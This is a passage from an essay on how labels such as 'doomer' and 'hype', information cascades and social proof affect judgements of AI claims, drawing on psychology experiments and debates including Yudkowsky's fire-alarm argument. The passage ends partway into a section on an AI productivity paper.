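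The linguist Emily Bender (2026) writes in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* that those who call AI opponents like her denialists portray them as afraid, badly informed or engaged in wishful thinking, when they are actively fighting the AI project. Her distinction is useful because a person can refuse to support a technology without doubting its abilities. She is less careful with her own opponents. The post refers to "AI boosters" and "tech bros", and her newsletter is called *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*.

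The essayist Freddie deBoer answered Mounk, who attributes disbelief to a wish for comfort, with a psychological explanation of belief. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer argues that people are naturally self-centred because consciousness makes them feel they are the protagonists of reality, so they find it hard not to think that they live in a special time. He says he isn't judging anyone's character and has to remind himself of this too.

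Both could be right about the psychology without settling anything about AI. If someone would have held a belief whatever the evidence, the fact that they hold it is not evidence for or against it (the likelihood ratio is 1), and readers should look at the evidence itself. DeBoer's explanation would become an argument about AI if he added a base rate, such as how often people who thought they lived at a turning point in history were right.

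### Experiments on attacks against scientists

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) made the fullest experimental comparison of personal attacks with criticism of evidence in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*. They ran the same experiment twice, first with 439 American college students taking psychology courses and then with 199 adults from 39 states, aged 23 to 83.

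Each participant read 24 scientific claims. Twelve were distractors, there to hide the purpose of the study. Six of the others stood alone, and the remaining six each came with one sentence attacking the research, the researcher or both. The claims were invented or unfamiliar so that participants would not already have firm opinions. In one of them, a Dr. Martinez of the University of Oklahoma reported that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Depending on the version of the questionnaire, participants then read one of these attacks:

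- Flawed evidence: he had no control group to compare the powder's users with.
- Fraud in this research: an official ethics committee found that he had fabricated some of the foot-powder data.
- Past fraud: the committee found fabricated data in one of his earlier papers.
- Conflict of interest: the powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years.
- Poor education: he got his advanced degree from a university known for very low standards.
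- Sloppiness: many researchers in his field felt that he was a sloppy researcher.

Participants rated their attitude to the truth of the claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). Barnes and colleagues compared each rating with the average for the same claim without any attack. The table gives the average shift towards opposition in points, with the effect size, Cohen's *d*, in brackets. Cohen's *d* is the average shift divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the shifts varied. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

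| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed evidence | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| Fraud in this research | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| Past fraud | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| Conflict of interest | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| Poor education | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
| Sloppiness | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

The first four attacks all lowered belief, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. The attacks on education and competence had no reliable effect. The students' shift after the charge of sloppiness would have been significant in a single test (*p* = .022), but it was not significant after Barnes and colleagues corrected for running six tests.

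They had expected fraud in the research itself to do the most damage, because it discredits both the data and the scientist, and purely personal attacks to do less than a flaw in the evidence. To explain why the results differed, they suggest that people trust a scientist partly for ability and partly for honesty and good intentions, and that attacks on honesty and intentions do more harm than attacks on ability. A second attack may then add little because the first has already destroyed most of the trust.

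It is reasonable to believe a claim less after learning of a conflict of interest, but the drops in belief were oddly similar. If Martinez fabricated the foot-powder data, his study gives the claim little or no support. Belief should fall less if he fabricated data in an earlier paper, because this study may still be sound. Yet past fraud lowered belief at least as much in both experiments. The participants seem to have reacted to Martinez's character and paid little attention to whether his misconduct affected this claim.

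The attacks on competence may also have failed because they were vague. The charges of fraud and conflict of interest were backed by specifics, either a committee's finding or eight years of payments, while "sloppy" was an unexplained opinion attributed to unnamed colleagues. A detailed list of Martinez's past errors might have worked much better. In AI, the label "grifter" alleges something like a conflict of interest but gives as little detail as "sloppy". It should therefore reduce belief in a claim if participants were responding to the type of charge, but have little effect if they were responding to the detail.

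The result may also not hold for experts. Barnes and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wolters and others in which the quality of a researcher's methods mattered much more than the source of funding. They think the results may differ because only the earlier study asked scientists. Few readers of AI news can judge the methods, so the non-scientists in the foot-powder experiment are probably the better comparison.

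### Whether the label "conspiracy theory" lowers belief

"Conspiracy theory" carries an obvious stigma, so it is a good test of whether a label alone can discredit a claim. In research published in 2016, the psychologist Michael Wood found that the label did not lower belief in the claims he attached it to, a result that Wood and Douglas also report. In *Call it a conspiracy*, Prims (2024) draws the same conclusion from earlier research, but adds that the label may still make people less willing to voice a belief.

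Prims herself studied how people apply the label to their own beliefs. In September 2020 she showed 254 people summaries of twenty real news articles, ten of which contained a conspiracy theory. They rated how true each article was and then decided whether it contained a conspiracy theory. On average they classified about 13 of the 20 correctly, and those who believed more of the conspiracy articles did worse (a correlation of −0.60). The trouble people had recognising theories they believed was greatest when they answered quickly. In a second study, giving participants a definition of "conspiracy theory" and asking them to apply it made them better at recognising these theories. But recognising a belief as a conspiracy theory did not make them give it up.

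These results suggest that people often call a story a conspiracy theory because they have already rejected it, so the label didn't cause their disbelief. They don't think of using the term for a story they accept.

Brotherton and Son (2021), in *Metacognitive Labeling of Contentious Claims*, found a similar pattern with the words "fact" and "opinion". They asked 211 students to rate fifty statements, such as "Hard work pays off", for how factual they were, how much they were matters of opinion, and how much the student agreed with them. The more the students agreed with a statement, the more factual they rated it, with a correlation of 0.52. Part of this is harmless, since almost everyone agreed that smoking causes lung cancer and correctly rated the statement as factual. In a second study, which analysed facts, opinions and conspiracy theories separately, the correlations were lower, at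 0.35, 0.31 and 0.27. Correlations of this size leave plenty of room for other influences, and they can't show which judgement came first.

A stigmatised label failed in Wood's experiment, while personal attacks worked in the foot-powder experiments. These results need not conflict, because participants learned something new about the scientist from the successful attacks, whereas a person who reads "conspiracy theory" above a familiar kind of story learns only that somebody disapproves of it.

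### Wording in texts about AI

Critics often complain that describing AI systems in human terms makes them seem more capable than they are. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language affects people's views of AI. The study recruited Americans online between January and May and analysed answers from the 815 who passed a reading test.

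Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered similar questions. Some read about large language models and others about the recommendation systems that choose what people see on services such as YouTube and Netflix. For each subject, half were assigned a version that described AI in human terms and half a version with the same content in plainer language. For example, the first version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

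The human terms had little or no effect on the answers. This could be because a single reading session can't change anyone's views of AI. To test this, Hou and colleagues gave a fifth group of 97 people articles warning of catastrophic risks, and this group's views changed substantially. Their articles differed in content as well as tone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alarming words, but it does show that the questions could detect a change.

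Hou and colleagues leave open whether years of exposure to such language would have an effect. They also changed descriptions of AI systems, not of the people making claims about them, and calling a recommendation system a "smart engine" is quite different from calling its inventor a grifter.

None of these experiments attached a discrediting label to someone who had made a claim about AI, so applying their results to "doomer" or "denialist" is an inference. The inference is weakest for people who already have strong views on AI or on a famous claimant such as Elon Musk, because Barnes and colleagues chose unknown scientists and unfamiliar claims. Researchers could easily test it directly by showing everyone the same forecast and evidence, and randomly varying whether a critic calls the forecaster a doomer, describes a specific financial interest, points out a flaw in the evidence or says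 nothing.

### Counting disbelief twice

Even if labels have little effect on average, a reader can still mistake a label for new evidence when the person who used it did so only because the claim seemed absurd.

Suppose a reader gives a new claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, because it goes far beyond anything existing models can do. A commentator then calls the claim hype. The reader has noticed that this commentator has been three times as likely to use the word for a false claim as for a true one. That is a likelihood ratio of one third, so the reader lowers the odds to 1 to 27, or just under 4%. Two more commentators with the same record also call the claim hype, and the reader adjusts the odds the same way for each, reaching 1 to 243, or about 0.4%.

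Now suppose that the commentators knew nothing the reader didn't, and called the claim hype only because it goes so far beyond existing models. Their record is good because they call far-fetched claims hype, and far-fetched claims are more often false. Among equally far-fetched claims, they use the word as often for true ones as for false ones. The reader's 10% estimate already accounts for how far-fetched the claim is, so the labels have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the estimate should have stayed at 10%. By counting the same reason four times, the reader has made it about 25 times too low.

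Mind War's essay could lead readers to doubt a claim because of a label applied to the person making it. Its example of cult-like thinking is the investor Marc Andreessen, who told the podcaster Joe Rogan that every major chatbot had achieved AGI three months earlier. The essay calls that absurd on every technical level. If so, the technical objections are the reason to disbelieve Andreessen, and the cult label gives a reader who accepts them no further reason to doubt him.

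Enthusiasts can also count the same evidence twice. Mounk thinks AI's importance is obvious from what the models can do, and he calls people who don't see it denialists. That label should not make readers more confident if they have already considered what the models can do, since the alleged denial consists of disagreeing with Mounk about the same facts.

A label carries information when the person using it knows something the reader does not. When Thomas Bloom called OpenAI's claim about ten Erdős problems a "dramatic misrepresentation", he knew what "open" meant on his own website, so someone who heard only his verdict had good reason to doubt the claim. Once he explained why, readers could weigh his explanation instead of the label. If the speaker knows nothing beyond the claim itself, the label should not change the reader's estimate of whether the claim is true.

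### One label for all of a speaker's claims

Another mistake is to let a label that someone earned with one claim count against everything else they say. People called conspiracy theorists often complain of this. *Beyond “Monologicality”?*, a 2017 interview study, found that many rejected the term because it puts reasonable doubts about a single event in the same category as very strange theories. One said the sensible people get "lumped together as loony, tin-foil crazies". Some also said that the term shifts the discussion from the argument to the person making it.

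They have an obvious interest in saying so, but there is independent evidence that critics do this. Wood and Douglas analysed 2,174 comments about the September 11 attacks on four news websites. Commenters who defended the official account brought up other conspiracy theories to dismiss them about nine times as often as conspiracy believers did. They tended to choose ridiculous ones, such as alien abductions, Bigfoot and shape-shifting reptiles, while believers usually cited less exotic ones, such as theories about President Kennedy's assassination. Such comparisons aren't always unfair, because people who believe one conspiracy theory do tend to believe others, but this tendency isn't evidence of whether a particular theory is true.

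"Doomer" also merges separate claims. Krueger makes at least three: that AGI may be about five years away, that superhuman AI will kill everybody, and that companies should stop immediately. Only the first is about capability, and a reader could find the second wildly exaggerated and still have no reason to reject the first. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, people who feared catastrophe were about as accurate on short-run questions as those who did not, so learning that a forecaster is a "doomer" should make little difference to how much a reader trusts their forecast of next year's benchmark scores.

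The label "denialist" can also mislead people. IBM's Arvind Krishna predicted that AI would write a much smaller share of code than Dario Amodei did, and for most businesses Krishna was closer to the truth. Anyone who had grouped him with people who think chatbots can't do anything useful would have missed the better forecast.

Doubt about one claim should sometimes extend to another, because the same fault could have produced both. A scientist who fabricated data once may do so again, and a company that announced old proofs as new may not have improved its checks. Readers should therefore ask whether the fault behind the label would also make the new claim more likely to be wrong. Fabrication could affect any of Martinez's papers, but an overly gloomy view of what superhuman AI would do wouldn't lead anyone to misreport a test score.

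### Labels as a cheap filter

The best defence of labels is that nobody has time to check every claim. An editor who receives hundreds of claimed breakthroughs has to reject most of them quickly, and "crank" or "hype" may be a rough but useful way to sort them.

Suppose an editor has 1,000 claims, of which 20 are true, and discards every claim that a certain critic has labelled hype. The critic has labelled 931 of the 980 false claims (95%) and 4 of the 20 true ones (20%). That leaves 65 claims, and by checking them all the editor finds the 16 true ones. Checking 65 claims at random would have found only one or two. The editor avoids checking 935 claims but misses the four true ones among them.

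If the critic had instead labelled 93.5% of the true claims and 93.5% of the false ones, the editor would still have 65 claims left, but again only one or two would be true. The labels help the editor only if the critic applies them to a much smaller share of true claims than of false ones. It is hard to know whether "hype" and "denialist" are used this way, because nobody seems to have kept count.

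Checking afterwards how many claims called "hype" were false can make the label look more accurate than it was. If people stop calling a claim hype once it comes true, nearly everything they still call hype will be false, even if they originally used the label at random. The same problem affects "conspiracy theory". Watergate was a real conspiracy, so few people now count the early suspicions about it as a conspiracy theory that came true. Measuring how well a label separates false claims from true ones requires a record of who used it, and for which claims, made before the outcome is known.

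*Some problems with particularism*, a 2022 philosophy paper, defends a general distrust of conspiracy theories on different grounds. It argues against particularism, the view that people should judge each such theory on its own evidence. According to the paper, most conspiracy theories that fit the evidence have been false, and most of the false ones fit the evidence. Fitting the evidence is therefore a poor sign of truth, and it makes sense to rely on how often such theories have been true in the past.

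This argument applies to some claims about AI. A forecast that AGI is "coming soon" fits nearly any evidence, and so does an assurance that machines will never "really" think. It is reasonable to start from the general record when judging such claims and to ask for something more specific. The argument doesn't apply to a forecast with a date and a scoring rule, because the outcome can contradict the forecast, or to a mathematical proof, because a specialist can point to any faulty line.

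Filtering also makes more sense when mistakes are easy to correct. If one editor wrongly rejects a breakthrough, another may publish it, or the claimant may come back with better evidence. The harm is greater if everyone uses the same critic's labels, because then nobody checks the four true claims. It is also greater when the claim is a warning, because people who wrongly dismiss a report that a model can break into computer networks may not get another chance to prepare.

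In the example, a claim that the critic labelled hype still has a 0.4% chance of being true. That is a good reason to check other claims first, but not to dismiss someone who has checked this one and found it correct. If true claims pass a test 95% of the time and false ones 1%, a pass would raise the probability from 0.4% to about 29%, and a pass on a second, independent test with the same error rates would raise it to more than 97%. When a proof comes with Lean code, a first check may take only some computer time, so an editor who discards the proof because its author is an "AI booster" saves very little work.

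## How other people's reactions shape belief

An editor who hears that two other editors have rejected a claim has some reason to reject it too. If he does, the next editor hears of three rejections, although the third may rest only on the first two. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) use a similar example, a paper that goes from journal to journal, to explain how an information cascade begins. In a cascade, people copy earlier choices one after another and ignore what they know themselves. Cascades grow out of social proof, the habit of taking other people's apparent beliefs as a guide to what is true, and they can form even when nobody involved is foolish or eager to fit in.

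### How a cascade starts

Suppose people take turns saying publicly whether a claim is true. At the outset, the claim is as likely to be true as false. Each person has one piece of private evidence, which points to the right answer two times in three. They also hear all the earlier answers, but not the reasons for them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

1. Ann goes first. She has only her own evidence, so she gives the answer it points to, which is "true". Everyone behind her can work out what her evidence was.
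2. Ben also says "true" if his evidence agrees with Ann's. If it doesn't, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Cara has now heard "true" twice. This would happen with probability 5/9 if the claim were true and 2/9 if it were false, so the two answers together have a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Her own evidence, if it points to "false", has a likelihood ratio of one half. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1.25 to 1, or a 56% chance that the claim is true. She therefore says "true" whatever her own evidence is.
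4. Dev knows that Cara would have said "true" in any case, so her answer tells him nothing. He is in the position she was in and gives the same answer. So does everybody after him.

If the claim is true, Ann and Ben both say "true" with probability 5/9, both say "false" with probability 2/9, and disagree with probability 2/9. When they disagree, their answers cancel out and Cara and Dev start afresh. The group therefore settles on the right answer five times for every two times it settles on the wrong one, so it is wrong 29% of the time, only slightly better than one person alone (33%). The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is about 0.05%. Better evidence helps, but if each person's evidence is right three times in four, the group still settles on the wrong answer 19% of the time.

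A group can end up with worse judgments when the first person to answer is better informed than the rest. If everyone knows that Ann, who answers first, has slightly better evidence than they do, Ben will follow her even when his own evidence points the other way, and the cascade starts after a single answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that the people after Ben would be better off if Ann's evidence were slightly worse than theirs, because Ben would then use his own. So when a famous mathematician is the first to react to a claimed proof, later reactions may add very little information about whether the proof is correct.

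Cascades are also easy to break, because they contain so little information. Even after millions of people have copied one another, a public fact slightly weaker than one person's private evidence can make people consult their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues modelled a queue of 1,000 people, each with private evidence that was right three times in four. Adding an average of ten public facts over the length of the queue raised the chance of ending in the right cascade from 81% to 98%.

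Unlike people in the model, people reacting to real AI claims can give reasons, as Thomas Bloom did when he corrected Kevin Weil's claim about the Erdős problems. A repost, a "like" or a joke conveys only a verdict, as in the model. Weil's claim spread among his OpenAI colleagues before Bloom corrected it, which looks like a short cascade, although the colleagues may have been acting out of loyalty.

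### Cascades in the laboratory

In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published a test of almost exactly this case. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and another held two *b*s and one *a*. The experimenters picked an urn at random without saying which. Six participants then took turns to draw a ball privately, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from. They earned money for being right. The early draws made a cascade possible in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41 of them (73%), sometimes on the wrong urn.

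Hung and Plott (2001) replicated the experiment in *Information Cascades*. They also observed substantial cascades in a version they added, which rewarded people for agreeing with the others. That version may be closer to public debate about AI, where commentators can lose readers or standing by disagreeing with their audience.

Laboratory cascades are less stable than the theory predicts. In later experiments with longer queues, they often collapsed and formed again, and when they changed direction, it was usually from the wrong answer to the right one. Some participants trusted the ball they had drawn even when the odds favored following the others. This made them more likely to answer wrongly, but it gave useful information to everyone after them.

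### Three ways to misjudge what others think

People in a cascade say what they believe. Cara's own evidence pointed to "false", but after hearing Ann and Ben she thinks "true" is more likely. A group can also look unanimous when its members privately disagree with the view they appear to hold.

In pluralistic ignorance, each person takes the others' apparent calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. For example, eight programmers may each be uneasy about a new AI model but not mention it. Each then concludes from the silence of the other seven that there is little to worry about.

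The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence", in which people hide a view because they think it is unpopular, and their silence makes it seem even less popular. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers think a breakthrough is near, but only 30 of them say so, while all 40 who disagree speak up. The majority view then makes up only 43% of the opinions people hear. If this discourages ten of the 30 from speaking, the share falls to 33%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

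Both groups lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If a manager surveys the eight programmers and emails the result to each of them separately, they all know that the others are uneasy, but none can be sure that the others know it too. If she reads the result aloud at a meeting, it becomes common knowledge, and anyone can bring up the subject without seeming odd.

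An anonymous poll helps distinguish a spiral of silence from a cascade. Its results will differ sharply from people's public statements in a spiral of silence but match them in a cascade. The only way to find the evidence hidden by a cascade is to ask people what they knew before they heard from anyone else.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which people filled in questionnaires in a room. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, the experimenters let in white smoke through a vent until it filled the room. Among people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who had been told to ignore it. When all three people in the room were real participants, somebody reported the smoke in only three of eight groups.

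If three people had each acted as they would have alone, at least one would have reported the smoke 98% of the time. The actual rate was 38%, so the presence of others greatly reduced reporting. The samples were small, however, and the 10% figure represents one person out of ten.

The result has several explanations. Another textbook, from Macmillan, attributes it to pluralistic ignorance, in which people see no one else acting and assume there is no cause for alarm. FORRT's *Bystander Effect* gives Latané and Darley's broader account of why bystanders fail to help. That account includes diffusion of responsibility, the assumption that someone else will deal with the problem. Alternatively, people may have suspected a fire but not wanted to look frightened.

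If calm neighbours convinced people that the smoke was harmless, the experiment shows that reactions can change belief, but if people stayed out of embarrassment, it shows only that reactions can change behaviour. Grace (2021) notes that Latané and Darley leaned towards the first explanation, and that participants who stayed said they had thought it wasn't smoke. But participants who were too embarrassed to leave might also have been too embarrassed to admit it.

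The result doesn't hold for every emergency. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of real public conflicts, in which at least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and most often when the most people were present. Part of the difference is arithmetic. If 22 people each have a 10% chance of helping, at least one will help 90% of the time. But this can't explain the smoke experiment, where a group of three was less likely to act than a single person. A more likely reason is that a fight is easy to recognize, while smoke could be steam. A new AI result is usually more like the smoke, because few people can tell what it means.

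### Yudkowsky's fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, applied the experiment to AI. He was answering people who thought it too early to work on making AGI safe and who expected to start when it was closer. His argument has roughly seven steps:

1. A fire alarm works by creating common knowledge. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that nobody will look foolish for leaving.
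2. Many people who say they are too uncertain about AI to act are really afraid of looking foolish.
3. Important inventions often seem decades away until shortly before they arrive, even to the inventors.
4. The date depends on what the best-informed people can do, but everyone else judges by what they themselves know.
5. Researchers also judge by how hard the work is with present tools, although better tools soon make it easy.
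6. Any sign that AGI is near will be open to dispute until AGI exists.
7. No event will therefore make it clearly acceptable to act, and people who wait for one will wait too long.

For step 3, Yudkowsky cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later. He also cites Enrico Fermi, who was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction and oversaw one in 1942. Yudkowsky chose these cases because they are striking, so they may not be typical. In MetaFilter's 2017 discussion of the essay, the commenter zabuni objected that AI had the opposite problem, because people had been calling it ten years away for longer than zabuni had been alive.

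Yudkowsky's point still holds in a weaker form despite this objection. He accepts that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right. But if experts are equally likely to say it when the invention is fifty years off and when it is two years off, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should reassure nobody. Similarly, if enthusiasts say "ten years" in every decade, the prediction is no reason for alarm. One reader of the essay, who expected AI to take longer than Yudkowsky did, thought his reasoning about hidden progress was technically true but not probabilistic enough. An absence of visible progress is still weak evidence that AGI is far off.

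Yudkowsky describes a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that most of the panel had no real model of future progress.

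The silence is weaker evidence than he suggests. A reader discussing *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models*, a reply to the essay, compared this kind of test to expecting climate scientists to predict the weather. Someone can have good reasons to think a goal is distant without knowing which small steps come next. The Winograd prediction also seems to have held up. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71% in February 2019, which the company presented as a record. Still, the panel had spoken confidently about decades and tentatively about two years, when people should normally be more confident about the shorter period.

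Step 6 is the most original part of the argument. Yudkowsky thinks the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, is partly justified, though enthusiasts often complain about it. The impressive tasks that machines master first will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When Deep Blue won at chess, observers learned something about AI, but they also learned that a program could play chess well without general intelligence. Critics can claim that any new success also didn't require general intelligence, and they will sometimes be right.

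*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists tasks that people had proposed as signs that AGI was near, including chess, Go, creating art and driving cars. Machines have since done them, but most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent.

### Do people need an alarm?

Grace disputes steps 1 and 7 because people often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, and the person sitting with actors stayed put. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. An alarm that people sometimes ignore also cannot, in theory, create common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, because anyone who hears it has to wonder whether people will ignore it this time.

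She suggests that an alarm may help because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Someone who gets up after smelling smoke may look nervous, but if a device is beeping, they can point to it. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay offered the simpler explanation that schools drill children to leave when the bell rings. Either mechanism could work for AI without universal agreement. A government could decide in advance to act when an AI system reaches a certain score on an outside test, and the official who acted could point to the rule.

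Grace's main objection is that people usually come to recognise a danger gradually. Evidence builds up, the discussion grows, and a few people risk embarrassment early, which makes it easier for others to do the same. She agrees that fear of looking foolish slows this process, perhaps badly, but doesn't think it stops the process.

The surveys she ran support her on this. Between 2016 and 2022, machine-learning researchers moved their forecasts for AI mathematics to dates more than twenty years earlier, without a single agreed event to prompt the change. But they answered privately and could have changed a forecast in a questionnaire while still keeping quiet at a conference, so the surveys don't show that the social pressure Yudkowsky described had eased.

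### Shumer's essay of February 2026

Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, posted the essay "Something Big Is Happening" on X in February 2026, and it drew tens of millions of views within days. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so the number of readers was much smaller, but few essays about AI have spread as widely.

Shumer began by asking readers to recall February 2020, when most people still thought warnings about the coronavirus were overblown. He thought AI had reached the same stage. He wrote that AI now did the technical work of his own job, that models released on February 5 had convinced him of this, and that other office workers would soon have the same experience. He admitted he had been giving friends and family a milder account because the honest one made him sound mad.

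That admission is a first-hand account of a spiral of silence. If many people in the industry were doing the same, outsiders had been hearing much calmer opinions than insiders held. Shumer's essay could then have spread widely because it let people say in public what they already thought. Someone could forward it to a relative to raise the subject without having to defend every sentence.

Shumer's essay contained some evidence too. Readers who had last tried a chatbot in 2023 learned that a programmer now relied on AI for most of his technical work, but people who used the new models every day got only one more anecdote. Shumer also had an AI business and a poor record. In 2024 he announced Reflection 70B as the best model that anyone could download, then apologised after outsiders failed to reproduce its scores.

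Gary Marcus called the essay hype and gave reasons. Shumer had offered no data to show that the models could build complicated programs without errors. He had also cited measurements by METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI models can complete, without explaining that the best-known figure is for tasks that a model completes only half the time. Other critics replied that programming is a special case, because a program can be run and tested immediately, unlike a legal brief or a business plan. These are good objections to Shumer's forecast for other professions, but they weaken his report about his own work less.

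The comparison with COVID-19 in early 2020 is weaker than it feels. In February 2020, epidemiologists understood that cases were multiplying because each infected person infected several others. Measurements of AI progress also showed rapid growth, but nobody had an equally good explanation of why it should continue or how quickly it would lead to job losses. The comparison also leaves out alarms about threats that proved much less serious, such as the 2009 swine flu.

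The view count doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. Those who shared the essay may have already agreed with it, and many shared it to argue with it.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about how fast the companies were developing their most advanced systems. Some of the signatories worked with models that the public had not seen, which put them in a better position than Shumer's readers. Their signatures could therefore reflect private evidence, as Ann's answer does in the queue.

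An outsider could learn only a little from the signatures about what the signers had seen. One person may sign because they think dangerous capabilities are months away, while another doubts this but thinks the companies are careless. A view about how fast companies should go also depends on how much risk a person will accept, so the letter was only indirectly a claim about AI capabilities. The list of names also leaves out everyone who read the letter and declined to sign.

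In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which asked for protection for staff who raise concerns. Two years later, more than eighty times as many people signed a letter from inside the industry. Staff may have become more worried, signing may have become less risky, or both. The companies had also grown, and the letters made different requests, so the increase can't be used to measure how opinion changed.

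An engineer at one of the companies who had thought she was almost alone in her worries could see from the letter that over a thousand colleagues and competitors shared them, and she knew that her managers could see it too. No new test result could have shown her that. This common knowledge makes a view easier to state, even if it gives nobody a new reason to hold it. For outsiders, then, the letter was probably weak evidence about AI, but much better evidence about what people in the industry were prepared to say.

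### When deferring is sensible

Deferring to others is usually wise. Most people cannot check a proof or test a model, and someone who trusted only their own judgement would be wrong far more often. Copying improves accuracy even in a cascade, where a person late in the sequence is right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for someone who relies on private evidence alone.

Experiments suggest that people may defer too little to others. In 2010 the economist Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 experiments based on the cascade model. When participants would have done best to follow the others against their own evidence, they earned on average only 53% of what they could have, barely more than by choosing at random.

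How much a person should defer to others depends on how many of them judged independently. In the table, each person's evidence is again right two times in three.

| Who answers | Chance that the group is wrong |
|---|---|
| One person | 33% |
| Majority of 3 who answer separately | 26% |
| Majority of 11 who answer separately | 12% |
| Majority of 101 who answer separately | less than 0.1% |
| A cascade of any length | 29% |

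Three people who write down their answers before talking to each other are more reliable than a million people in a cascade, where each person follows those who answered earlier. Someone who sees a million people agree should therefore find out how they came to agree before giving weight to the number.

People who have never spoken may still not be fully independent, because they may have read the same article or worked with the same model. If *n* people make equally good estimates and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) fully independent people. For 1,100 people, that is about ten if the correlation is 0.1 and about 92 if it is 0.01. Nobody has measured the correlation among the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier", but it was unlikely to be close to zero, because many of them worked at the same companies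 and had seen the same internal results.

The formula also shows why a few careful checks can outweigh many reactions. When nine mathematicians verified OpenAI's result on Erdős's unit-distance problem in May 2026, each could look for a mistake in the argument itself. Thousands of people who then repeated that the nine had approved it added no further checks.

Someone who defers to others can still share her evidence by saying both what it suggests and what she believes overall. Cara could say that her own evidence points to "false" but that, having heard Ann and Ben, she thinks "true" is slightly more likely. Dev would then know what she knew. A programmer who finds that a new model fails at her work can say so, even if the experts' praise has persuaded her that the model is a real advance.

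## Claims that were accepted too easily

Deferring to others works badly when they checked a claim less carefully because they liked it. Unequal scrutiny means checking unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence, and it can mislead even someone who makes no mistakes in what she checks. Suppose five studies find that AI coding tools save time and five find that they don't, and three in each group have a serious flaw that careful reading would reveal. A reader who hopes the tools work reads only the five unwelcome studies carefully, rejects three, and is left with five studies in favour of the tools and two against. A reader with the opposite hope ends up with the opposite count. Unequal scrutiny can therefore produce undue belief in AI's failures as easily as in its successes.

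### The death-penalty experiment

The classic experiment is in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 48 with firm views, half in favour and half opposed. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so neither side consistently had the better evidence.

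The students saw each result first, then a description of the method with criticisms of it. They rated how well each study had been done on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other one, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. After both groups had read the same mixed evidence, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour and opponents 1.7 points further against.

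Only the finding about ratings has held up. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got very similar ratings, and their participants also reported moving apart. But the 1979 design had no comparison group and relied on people's own reports of how their views had changed. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, both supporters and opponents moved towards the evidence they were given. They add that none of the earlier replications that measured opinions before and after found the groups moving apart.

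The lopsided ratings also don't prove bias, because someone with good reasons to believe one thing should be suspicious of a study that finds the opposite. Every student received the criticisms, so the experiment shows that people judge the same flaws differently, not that they look harder for flaws in unwelcome studies. Still, people do respond to evidence they dislike, which is encouraging because it means a correction can work if it reaches them.

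### A paper on AI and materials discovery

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics PhD student at MIT, posted a paper about an American company that had given an AI tool to its materials scientists. The company supposedly had more than a thousand researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the paper claimed that teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

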